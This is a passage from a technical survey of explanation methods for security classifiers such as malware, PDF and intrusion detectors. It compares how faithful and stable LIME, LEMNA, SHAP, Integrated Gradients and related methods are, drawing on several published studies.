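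A linear surrogate can also have a low average error and still get the model's score wrong at the input it explains. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with a method whose surrogate should match the model's score exactly at that input. LIME had the lower error overall, but its advantage was larger the more it missed that score (a correlation of 0.92) and disappeared when it matched the score. An analyst reviewing one flagged file would probably prefer the surrogate that matches the model's score for that file.

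### LEMNA: several lines instead of one

Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA to fix two faults of LIME: the assumption that the score is locally linear, and the assumption that features act independently. For the first they replaced the single line with a mixture of K lines,

y = Σₖ πₖ ( βₖ · x + εₖ )

where βₖ holds the coefficients of line k, πₖ is its weight and εₖ is random error. An iterative procedure called expectation maximization assigns each perturbed copy to one of the lines, refits every line to its own copies, and repeats until the lines stop moving. LEMNA then picks the line that best matches the classifier near the input and ranks the features by that line's coefficients.

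For the second fault they added a constraint called fused lasso:

Σⱼ | βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎ | ≤ S, for every line k

This caps the total difference between the coefficients of neighboring features, so neighbors get similar coefficients and appear in the explanation as a group. In a negative product review, for example, the method should highlight the whole phrase "not worth the price" rather than just the word "not".

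LEMNA's 2018 results were strong on networks that find function starts in compiled code. Its error was between 0.0102 and 0.0196, depending on the compiler's optimization level, while LIME's was between 0.1527 and 0.1784. Wiping the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest, out of 200, changed the label in at least 75% of cases. Keeping only those five bytes and randomizing the rest preserved the label in 85% to 90% of cases.

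Warnecke and colleagues later found that LIME outperformed LEMNA on all four systems they tested. Bhusal and colleagues write that LEMNA may do worse than both LIME and SHAP in security applications, but they cite only Warnecke and colleagues' comparison, in which LEMNA outperformed SHAP on average. LEMNA's poor reputation therefore comes from one set of measurements, made with a re-implementation.

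Neighboring columns in a feature table have no natural order, so both teams switched fused lasso off for the PDF classifier by setting S to 10,000, which is too loose to constrain anything. Fused lasso therefore cannot explain the result on feature tables, but the mixture might. With three lines and 135 features, Warnecke and colleagues had to estimate 405 coefficients from 500 perturbed copies. Guo and colleagues used six lines and so had 810 coefficients, more than the number of copies. A model with that many coefficients can match the scores closely while putting weight on the wrong features. This could explain why LEMNA did not produce good explanations on Mimicus+ despite its small errors, but not why it did well in its designers' own feature tests. The number of lines may also not be decisive, since going from six to four on one of the function-start networks raised the error only from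 0.0102 to 0.0105.

On sequences, the constraint is active and very tight. Warnecke and colleagues set S to 0.001 for DAMD, so no two coefficients in one regression line could differ by more than 0.001, across as many as 520,000 instructions. Unsurprisingly, LEMNA marked thousands of those instructions as relevant.

The remedy also has a conceptual gap, because giving two features equal weights groups them but doesn't show that they act together. The two JavaScript markers can get equal weights whether the detector needs both or only one. A perfect fit doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Two lines, x₁ + x₂ and the constant 1, reproduce every score of the toy detector for which either marker is enough. The flagged file lies on the constant line, whose coefficients are both zero, so the analyst would learn nothing from ranking them.

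### Explanations with nothing in them

A surrogate model can be fitted meaningfully only if the classifier puts some perturbed copies in the opposite class. Without such copies, SHAP returned only zeros for one harmless Android app. Warnecke and colleagues say that about half the copies should ideally be in the opposite class, but they found that 5%, or 25 out of 500, is sometimes enough. Only 31% of the harmless apps in Drebin+ reach that 5% threshold, so they estimate that more than 65% of the whole dataset has degenerate explanations.

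The problem is worst for harmless apps because these methods only remove features, so they cannot add a suspicious permission that the app lacks. A harmless app also tends to have many features that the classifier treats as benign, so removing a random selection of them seldom changes its label. A surrogate fitted to raw scores instead of labels can use small variations in those scores, but a complexity penalty can easily shrink the resulting weights to zero.

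Analysts need explanations of harmless verdicts too, especially when they have to find out why the classifier missed malware. An attacker may also benefit from inputs that produce no explanation. White-box methods avoid this problem because they work from the network's parameters. For the app on which SHAP returned only zeros, the gradient pointed to the touchscreen feature, the launcher category and the internet permission. Warnecke and colleagues considered this combination an artifact of the dataset, since all three are also common in malicious apps. The gradient therefore revealed a probable defect in the classifier that SHAP did not show.

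Filling the gaps with values from malicious apps instead of zeros might push more copies across the boundary. It would also create more combinations that no real app contains, which is another source of error.

### Questions about traffic that cannot exist

An intrusion detector might receive a record of a network connection with its protocol, its duration, and its longest, shortest and mean packet length. LIME perturbs these values separately, so it can easily produce a connection whose mean packet is longer than its longest packet, or one that has TCP flags but doesn't use TCP. The detector still returns a score for such records, but nothing in its training made those scores sensible.

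El-Mahmoud and colleagues turned this concern into a definition. They write down a set of rules R and call an input rule-valid if it obeys them all:

V = { x : r(x) = 1 for every rule r in R }

The rules fall into four types. Domain rules require, for instance, that durations are not negative and that each record has exactly one protocol. Order rules require the maximum to be at least the mean, and the mean at least the minimum. Gate rules set TCP-only fields to zero for other protocols. Derived-field rules cover quantities computed from others, such as a range that must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

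Their theorem concerns two classifiers, f and g, that give identical answers to every query inside V. If an explanation method makes only queries inside V when run on f, it returns the same explanation for g. The proof compares runs of the method on both classifiers with the same random numbers. The first query depends only on the input and the random numbers, so it is the same in both runs, and since it lies in V, the answers match. Each later query depends only on what came before, so the queries and answers continue to match, and both runs end with the same explanation. Conversely, if the answer to one query outside V can change the explanation, two sets of answers can agree on every query inside V and still lead to different explanations.

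If every real PDF had either both JavaScript markers or neither, the toy detector that needs only one marker and the one that needs both would agree on every real file. Occlusion would still give them opposite explanations, because it queries files with a single marker. Whether that is a fault depends on the attacker. Such files are unusual, but somebody could make one, and then the difference between the detectors would matter a great deal. Rules that follow from arithmetic, such as that a maximum can't be lower than the mean, are therefore safer to impose than rules about what files normally look like.

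"Identical answers" is also a stronger condition for white-box methods than it sounds. Suppose an input is valid only if v = 0, and let f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v. The two functions have the same value at every valid input, but their gradients are (0, 0) and (0, 1). A gradient method would explain them differently even if it evaluated only points in V, because the gradient also depends on the function's values just outside V.

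To test the effect in practice, El-Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt four methods. Their version of LIME draws a protocol from the training data and the other categorical features from records with that protocol, then adds random noise to the continuous features. A repair routine restores the order of the statistics, zeroes fields that don't apply and recomputes derived ones. The surrogate is unchanged. They ran the original and rebuilt versions on four public datasets with three classifiers: a deep network, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees.

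In the table, overlap is the share of top-ranked features that repeated runs have in common, so 1 means the lists are identical. Fidelity is the correlation score used in the earlier comparison of methods.

| Dataset | Classifier | Overlap, standard LIME | Overlap, rule-respecting | Fidelity, standard LIME | Fidelity, rule-respecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | deep network | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
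| NSL-KDD | random forest | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | deep network | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | random forest | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | XGBoost | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15 | deep network | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
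| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | deep network | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | random forest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize the six settings in which standard LIME was perfectly repeatable, with an overlap score of 1. Rule-respecting sampling lowered the mean overlap there to 0.575, but a score of 1 cannot rise. In the other six settings, it raised the overlap every time, from a mean of 0.31 to 0.58. The rule-respecting version is about equally repeatable everywhere, while standard LIME was either perfect or poor depending on the dataset. Perfect repeatability from a method based on random sampling should perhaps have raised suspicion. It evidently came from the way LIME built its copies, so an analyst could not take it as a sign that the explanations reflected something solid in the classifier.

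The fidelity score changed sign in five of the twelve comparisons, including all four with the deep network, and in four of the five it went from positive to negative. Averaged over the datasets, LIME's fidelity on the deep network dropped from 0.28 to −0.07. These changes don't establish that respecting the rules made the explanations worse, because the fidelity test can break the same rules. It replaces individual features with average values, which can, for instance, pair an average maximum with an unusually high mean. Such a test may well favor explanations built from rule-breaking queries. El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to tests of this kind, showing that if a test's result depends on answers outside V, valid behavior alone doesn't determine the score.

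The experiment also changed the sampling and the repair together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not count how many of standard LIME's queries broke a rule, although that number is relevant to their theory. In their theory, the chance that two classifiers receive different explanations when they behave identically on valid inputs is at most the chance that a run includes at least one rule-breaking query.

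Methods agreed with one another somewhat more under the rules, with an average rank correlation of 0.366 compared with 0.217 for the standard versions. Part of this increase comes from the design, because the new versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain the same network from the same kind of baseline. Their correlation with each other exceeded 0.9 on three datasets. The rankings also helped somewhat with pruning. Using the Integrated Gradients ranking, the researchers removed 90.5% of the input columns with a median loss of 0.89 points in weighted F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. The rules made explanations slower, however. LIME took 1.7 seconds to explain one verdict of the deep network under the rules, compared with 0.09 seconds without them.

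### Saturated slopes and arbitrary starting points

White-box methods avoid random copies but have other weaknesses. The toy detector showed that a gradient can vanish once a score reaches its ceiling. In a real network, the effect depends on where the ceiling is. Many classifiers end with a sigmoid function, which squeezes the output p into the range from 0 to 1 and has slope p(1 − p). At p = 0.999 this slope is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5, which shrinks the gradients of all features by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Saturation of neurons deeper inside the network distorts the ranking, because these neurons block the signal from some features and not from others.

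Warnecke and colleagues found that plain gradients performed nearly as well as Integrated Gradients on the two feature-table networks but much worse on DAMD and VulDeePecker, whose convolutional and recurrent networks have more stages at which a signal can get lost. These results are consistent with saturation, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT avoid saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, so their explanations depend on the choice of baseline. The usual choice is all zeros. Both methods multiply by the difference between a feature's value and its baseline value, so a feature that is absent from the file then always gets a score of zero, even if its absence affected the verdict. Warnecke and colleagues found at least one font in 98.4% of harmless PDFs but in only 20.8% of malicious ones, and fonts were among the main features that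 Integrated Gradients identified for harmless verdicts. The network may classify a file as malicious partly because it has no fonts, but neither method can show this with a zero baseline.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues' version of DeepLIFT differs from the standard one only in its baseline, so comparing the two shows how much the baseline matters. The new baseline is a real training record close to the decision threshold instead of a row of zeros. It barely changed the fidelity score, which rose from 0.51 to 0.54. They then altered records with an attack designed to evade the detector, repaired them to obey the rules, and compared the explanations before and after. The average similarity between explanations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was −0.02 with the zero baseline and 0.45 with the new one. For Integrated Gradients, whose path also changed, similarity improved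 from 0.21 to 0.41, but fidelity fell from 0.57 to 0.43. The rule-respecting versions of LIME and SHAP did slightly worse than the standard ones on the same attack, which suggests that the gain came from the baseline and not from obeying the rules.

None of this identifies a correct baseline, because the choice depends on the question. A record near the threshold is suitable for explaining what pushed a connection's score past it, and a baseline of zeros for explaining what the connection's contents contributed in total.

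A more basic doubt is whether an explanation depends at all on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed testing this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and explaining the same input again. Bhusal and colleagues recount that the attributions of some methods hardly changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these methods cannot reveal much about what the trained network learned.

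The randomization check can mislead on tabular features because gradient times input assigns zero to every absent feature, whatever the weights are. If 100 of a PDF's 135 features are absent, those 100 attributions will match before and after randomization, and the two explanations may look alike only because they describe the same file. Comparing only the features that are present is fairer. Even then, passing the check proves little, since a method that returned random numbers would also pass.

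Many methods give similar attributions whichever class the network predicts, a related failing that Bhusal and colleagues mention. Some of this similarity is unavoidable for a detector with two classes. If the two scores add up to 1, the gradient for "harmless" is the gradient for "malicious" with every sign reversed, so a list of features ranked by gradient size, ignoring sign, is the same for both.

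### A limit on complete and linear attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a common kind of question, a large family of methods cannot be reliable. The family includes every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, which their designers presented as strengths.

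Integrated Gradients can give a feature the same attribution whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose a detector scores a connection with a mean packet length of 500 bytes at 0.9, and the analyst wants to know whether an attacker could lower the score by sending slightly shorter packets. Two detectors that use only this feature could both output 0.9 at 500 bytes and 0.2 at the baseline of zero, yet between 450 and 550 bytes the first rises from 0.85 to 0.95 while the second falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Slightly shorter packets would lower the first detector's score and raise the second's, but Integrated Gradients attributes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to packet length in both cases.

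The proof generalizes this construction. Near the input, the model can behave in whichever way the analyst is trying to detect. Further away, whoever builds the counterexample can raise or lower the score until the attribution takes any value they like. So for any two local behaviors there are models that show them and share an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in the language of statistical tests. For any rule that decides between the two behaviors from the attribution alone,

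specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly recognizes one behavior and the other, both measured on the model where the rule does worst. A coin toss already reaches the bound, so no rule can do better than guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the class of models must be rich enough to contain the counterexamples, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Second, the feature must be able to vary around its present value. Packet lengths and durations can, but the PDF classifier's 0-or-1 features cannot. Explanations can still fail on binary features, though. The two toy detectors use them, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot distinguish one detector from the other.

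Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result may not hold for the networks people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none from security. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the predictions by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

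The theorem is consistent with the good results of Integrated Gradients in deletion tests, because deletion moves a feature all the way to a baseline, while the theorem is about small changes around the feature's present value. A complete attribution can still help an analyst see which contents of a file account for its score, but the analyst should not rely on it to predict how an attacker's small changes would alter the verdict.

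For that purpose, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the classifier directly. Suppose the score cannot change faster than a known rate L. To find out whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε, one can try n random values in that range. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive feature with probability at least

1 − ( 1 − 2ε / (Lδ) )ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially when several features may change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 queries for 90%. A team that runs its own detector can often make that many queries for an important alert. The queries would still have to follow the protocol's rules, or the answers would again describe traffic that cannot occur.

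The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover gradients when the steps are small enough, and how small depends on the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) closed much of that gap in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They start with all the models a user considers possible and discard those that give a different score for the input. Then they discard those that give a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step further limits how the remaining models can classify other inputs. In the version of November 2026, they prove that gradients fail this test if the model may be any differentiable function, and that SHAP fails it if the model may be any decision tree. Counterfactual explanations, which show a similar input with the opposite verdict, also fail for differentiable functions.

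The same methods become informative when the model is simple enough. Gradients are informative if the score's slope and curvature are bounded by small values, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying explanations together with facts about the model, such as how stable its decisions are. In the packet-length example, the gradient at 500 bytes on its own describes the detector only at that length. If the score's slope were guaranteed to change little within 50 bytes, an analyst could use the gradient to predict the effect of packets up to 50 bytes shorter.

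## Why explanations differ between methods and between runs

An analyst who doubts an explanation can try a different method or run the same one again. The new explanation often highlights different features. Sometimes this exposes a mistake, and sometimes both explanations are correct but describe different things.

### Counting shared features

The usual comparison counts how many features two top-ranked lists have in common. Warnecke and colleagues define this top-k overlap as

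overlap(A, B) = |Tₖ(A) ∩ Tₖ(B)| / k

where Tₖ(A) is the set of the k features that explanation A ranks highest. Suppose two methods explain the same PDF and k = 5. One lists `count_js`, `count_javascript`, `count_action`, `count_font` and `version`. The other lists `count_js`, `count_action`, `title_num`, `count_page` and `createdate_tz`. They share two features, so the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4.

The measure ignores the order of features within each list. Its values should be compared with chance, because two lists of k features drawn at random from n have an average overlap of k/n. For lists of ten, that is 0.07 with the PDF classifier's 135 features and 0.26 with a detector that has 38. An overlap of 0.3 therefore shows weak agreement for the PDF classifier and almost none for the other detector.

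### Different methods, one verdict

Bhusal and colleagues also ran five other attribution methods on the DeepLog window where the gradient favored event 4 and Integrated Gradients favored event 10. The event types in the window were 4, 10, 9, 13, 6, 7, 10, 13, 6 and 10. Gradient times input and DeepLIFT also favored event 4, which other methods scored as evidence against an anomaly. LIME and occlusion favored event 10, which occurs three times. LIME gave some events no weight.

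DeepAID looks for the most similar normal sequence and shows what differs. In this case, it left all ten events unchanged and replaced the event that followed them, an exception (event 9), with a successful verification (event 1). DeepAID therefore identified the event that DeepLog failed to predict, while the other seven methods scored the events that led up to it.

For the PDF classifier, the same researchers listed each method's top ten features for a set of malicious files. The table shows how many features each pair of lists shares.

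| | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| LIME | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| SHAP | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients listed the same features in the same order. Integrated Gradients and LIME agreed about as much as two random lists, which would share 0.7 features on average.

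VulDeePecker, the network that looks for vulnerabilities in code, gave similar results. Warnecke and colleagues found that all six methods chose different top tokens, even though a snippet has at most 50 tokens. In one snippet, which copies a string with `strcpy`, relevance propagation counted the variables `i` and `n` as evidence of a vulnerability, while LIME counted both as evidence against it.

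*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared five explanation methods on a random forest that detects Android malware using 295 features. The methods were LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, and two that return if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. The study measured agreement with the Dice coefficient, which equals top-k overlap when both lists have the same length. For lists of up to 20 features, average agreement stayed below 0.3 on every dataset. For one malicious app, LIME gave the permission to read text messages a small positive weight, while SHAP and LEMNA both ranked it first by magnitude, SHAP with a negative weight and LEMNA with a positive one.

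Explanation methods also disagree outside security. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Hardly any compared the raw scores, which they considered to be on different scales. They looked instead for differences in the top features, their order and their signs.

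Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures, including top-k overlap. A much stricter one counts a feature as shared only if it has the same rank and sign in both lists. On a recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on this measure for the top 11 words.

### Whether disagreement means error

Two explanation methods can disagree even about a simple linear model. For example, suppose a detector computes the score 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.9x₃, and a file has the first two features but not the third. The gradient is (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), so it ranks the missing feature first. Gradient times input is (0.5, 0.2, 0), so it ranks the missing feature last. Both are correct, because the gradient measures how much the score would change if the third feature were added, while gradient times input measures how much each feature present in the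 file added to the score.

These two methods shared only one feature on the PDF classifier, and Krishna and colleagues found that they disagreed strongly and consistently on tabular data. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, however, agreed consistently on both. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the formulas themselves and would remain even if every calculation were perfect. Two methods can also give the same event opposite signs without contradicting each other. For example, an event may have raised DeepLog's score compared with an empty window, even though a slightly larger input value at that position would lower it.

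Some disagreements do reveal errors, though. LIME and SHAP both estimate what happens when features are missing, so their opposite signs for the text-message permission are more likely to reflect an error. The conflict could arise because they weight the altered copies differently. Removing the permission and querying the classifier again would show whether the permission raises or lowers this app's score when its other features stay the same, which is probably what the analyst wanted to know.

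Few people measure fidelity when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Of the fourteen participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed measuring fidelity. The study did not include security analysts, but choosing an explanation by favorite method is no more reliable in security than elsewhere.

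*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with the developer setting the amount of disagreement during training. This may well produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement is poor evidence of fidelity. The explanations from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP agreed completely for both toy detectors, yet did not distinguish one detector from the other.

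### The same method, run twice

Differences between runs are harder to justify than differences between methods, since the method, the classifier and the input are all the same. They occur because LIME, SHAP and LEMNA generate new randomly altered copies of the input on every run.

Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured how much the top ten features, or the top 50 for bytecode, overlapped between runs. Six years later, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues repeated the test on five datasets with two random seeds in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026). LEMNA does not support datasets with more than two classes, so it has no values for those.

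| Year | Input | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Android app features | 0.480 | 0.257 | 0.421 | under 0.01 |
| 2020 | PDF features | 0.446 | 0.411 | 0.304 | 0.07 |
| 2020 | Android bytecode | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.016 | close to 0 |
| 2020 | C/C++ code | 0.446 | 0.440 | 0.416 | 0.20 or more |
| 2026 | PDF features | 0.116 | 0.170 | 0.381 | 0.07 |
| 2026 | Phishing websites | 0.559 | 0.771 | 0.704 | 0.26 |
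| 2026 | Network intrusion | 0.419 | 0.532 | 0.740 | 0.26 |
| 2026 | Windows malware | 0.192 | 0.229 | – | 0.10 |
| 2026 | Network attack types | 0.560 | 0.586 | – | at most 0.26 |

The 2020 averages were 0.353 for LIME, 0.289 for LEMNA and 0.279 for SHAP, so roughly two thirds of a list changed from one run to the next. The 2026 results are no better for PDFs, where LIME barely beat chance, but they are clearly better for phishing websites. Chance explains only part of this difference, because LIME's stability is still 0.05 for PDFs and 0.40 for phishing websites on a scale where random lists score 0 and identical lists score 1. The phishing data has fewer features, so LIME estimates fewer coefficients from the same number of copies, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

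LIME's score on PDFs fell from 0.446 to 0.116 between the two studies, although both used 135 features from the same kind of data. One likely reason is that they prepared the features differently. Warnecke and colleagues used zeros and ones and made copies by setting features to zero, so a feature absent from a file never varied and could not enter the list by accident. Shreekumar and colleagues rescaled every feature to an average of zero, so any of the 135 could enter the list. They do not state how many copies LIME and SHAP used, so that number may also have differed.

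### Where the variation comes from

A classifier always gives the same copy the same score. If its scores were exactly linear over all the copies, any large enough sample would give the same surrogate, apart from small effects of the complexity penalty. Runs therefore differ because either the sample has too few copies for the number of features or the scores are not linear. Warnecke and colleagues similarly conclude that the classifiers are less simple near the input than these methods assume.

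A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each feature stays in about half of m copies, and that the scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of one coefficient is then about

2s / √m

and the standard error of the gap between two coefficients is √2 times as large. With s = 0.2 and 500 copies, that comes to 0.025. If two features have true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09, they will swap places in about 35% of runs. Features with much larger coefficients will hold their positions, so most of the turnover should happen near the bottom of the list.

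LEMNA's results can be even less stable. Warnecke and colleagues found that, in two runs on the same PDF, some features ranked near the top in one run received very little relevance in the other. Near-ties cannot explain such a drop. LEMNA fits several lines and keeps only one, so a new sample might lead it to keep quite a different one.

### More copies, exact formulas and fixed seeds

Drawing more copies reduces the error, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many copies. In the example above, reducing the chance of a swap from 35% to about 2% would take 12,800 copies instead of 500.

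In the 2020 tests, LIME took 0.028 seconds per PDF, SHAP 0.43 seconds and LEMNA 2.6 seconds, excluding the time to create and classify the copies. If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, 12,800 copies would take LIME 0.7 seconds per PDF and LEMNA about a minute, which is practical for a single alert. On Android bytecode, however, LEMNA already averaged 690 seconds per app, and the same increase would raise that to about five hours. In newer tests on about 2,000 PDFs, Shreekumar and colleagues needed 194 seconds with LIME, 402 with SHAP and 2,297 with LEMNA, but only 11 with Integrated Gradients, which gives the same answer every time.

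Exact calculation, where possible, removes sampling error. One of Krishna and colleagues' datasets had only seven features, so they could compute Shapley values from all 128 combinations. They also increased the number of copies LIME used until its results stopped changing. The methods still disagreed. Sampling noise therefore explains why the same method gives different results between runs, but it does not explain most of the disagreement between methods.

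The TreeSHAP algorithm computes Shapley values without random copies for classifiers built from decision trees. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed it on detectors of attacks against connected devices such as cameras and sensors. Explaining 5,000 records took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost and 701 seconds for a random forest of 150 deep trees. TreeSHAP does not work on deep networks, so a team that wants exact values in reasonable time may have to change its classifier.

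Fixing the random seed takes much less computation and also makes every run identical. But it does not make the explanations more accurate, and it hides the variation between runs, which is the only warning of unreliability that LIME users get without extra work. A team that needs reproducible reports can fix the seed for the final version, but it should compare results from several seeds first.

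Perfect repeatability is also little evidence that an explanation is faithful. The plain gradient is perfectly repeatable, yet it has a poor deletion score on Android bytecode. Fan and colleagues give a more extreme example from image recognition. An edge detector marks the same outlines in a picture every time, so it would pass any stability test without using the classifier at all.

### The same method after retraining

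Security teams retrain their classifiers often, and explanations can change even when the verdicts do not. Fan and colleagues tested this by training nearly identical random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. The forests were about equally accurate, and their own rankings of the ten most informative features were almost the same. For malware detection and for sorting malware into families, LIME and SHAP kept about 85% of their top features from one forest to the next. Anchor and LORE kept less than 60%, and LEMNA less than 40%.

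The methods also drew new copies for each forest, so these figures combine the effects of retraining and sampling. LIME's run-to-run stability must therefore have been high in this setting, and far higher than the table shows for deep networks. The classifier, the features and the number of copies could all have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

LORE plainly made an error on an app from the GoldDream family. In its rule for the forest with 99 trees, the app did not call the function for sending text messages, but in its rule for the forest with 100 trees, it did. The app had not changed, so one of the rules was wrong about it.

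Warnecke and colleagues ran a cleaner test, though for another purpose. They trained three networks to imitate the verdicts of an original one and explained all of them with relevance propagation. The top ten features overlapped with those of the original by about 0.7 for Android apps and only 0.55 for PDFs. Because relevance propagation involves no sampling, all of that difference comes from the networks. This is also consistent with a discrepancy between two studies of PDF classifiers, both of which used networks that were more than 99% accurate. The two JavaScript counts dominated malicious verdicts in the explanations that Warnecke and colleagues examined, including those from Integrated Gradients, but neither count appears in the top ten that Bhusal and colleagues obtained from the same method.

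Redundant features make such differences possible. Tolay found that XGBoost's built-in importance scores were heavily concentrated on a single feature, `Number`, whose values differed sharply between harmless and malicious traffic. When Tolay retrained the model without it, the F1 score fell from 0.985597 to 0.985574. The two models perform almost identically, but a correct explanation of the retrained one cannot include the feature that the original seemed to depend on most. If explanations change after a model is updated, that doesn't necessarily mean that either the old or the new explanation is wrong.

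### Small changes to the input

Even with a fixed classifier and no random sampling, an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. A common measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖ r(x) − r(x′) ‖ / ‖ x − x′ ‖, for x′ within a distance ε of x

Here r(x) is the vector of attributions and x′ is a nearby input, so a low value means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Bhusal and colleagues measured averages of 4.87 for both Integrated Gradients and occlusion, 8.75 for SHAP, 12.34 for the gradient and 14.67 for LIME. LIME's value includes sampling noise, because its explanation would change even if the input stayed the same.

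A high L does not always mean that an explanation is wrong. Suppose the toy detector min(1, x₁ + x₂) accepts fractions, and the input changes from (0.5, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.51), which takes the score to its ceiling of 1. The gradient drops from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so the ratio of attribution change to input change is about 71. Integrated Gradients moves only from (0.5, 0.49) to about (0.495, 0.505), a ratio of about 0.8. The gradient is correct at both inputs, because small increases raise the score below the ceiling and have no effect above it. L also depends on the scale of the attributions, since doubling them all doubles L, and an explanation that is the same for every input gets the best possible value, 0.

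Fan and colleagues compared real apps instead of slightly altered ones. They reasoned that apps from the same malware family behave alike and should get similar explanations, while apps from different families should get different ones. On a dataset of 36 families, with five features per explanation, LIME's explanations had a similarity of 0.840 within families and 0.229 between them. SHAP's figures were 0.452 and 0.099, and LEMNA's were 0.179 and 0.035. LORE's explanations for two apps from one family had nothing in common, and one of them was nearly the same as its explanation for an app from another family. Fan and colleagues call this measure robustness, but it involves no attacker. It also assumes that the classifier recognizes every member of a family in the same way. If the classifier doesn't, a faithful explanation would score badly.

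Tolay's August 2026 test controls the changes more tightly. The data come from 105 connected devices under 33 types of attack. Tolay took 100 traffic records, half of them attacks, and made random changes to nine continuous measurements, such as packet rate and average size. The changes were set at 1% of each measurement's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Tolay counted a changed record only if the verdict stayed the same and the estimated probability of an attack moved by no more than 0.05. The explanations came from TreeSHAP, which does not use random sampling.

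Tolay compared the top five features by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list. If one of the five is replaced, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The average scores were 0.885 for the random forest, 0.866 for a single decision tree and 0.783 for XGBoost. XGBoost's median was 0.67, so a typical harmless change replaced one of the five features. Its average fell to 0.749 when the changes were twice as large and rose to 0.818 when they were half as large.

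These numbers are fairly reassuring for an analyst who reads only the top of the list. They may somewhat overstate stability, because the test excluded every change that moved the probability by more than 0.05. The models were also tree-based, so the results are little guide to how deep networks would behave. The attributions shifted more for attacks, which an analyst is most likely to investigate, than for harmless traffic. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity in direction between the single decision tree's original and new attributions averaged 0.999 for harmless records and 0.909 for attacks. XGBoost's figures were 0.982 and 0.928.

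## Inputs altered to change the explanation

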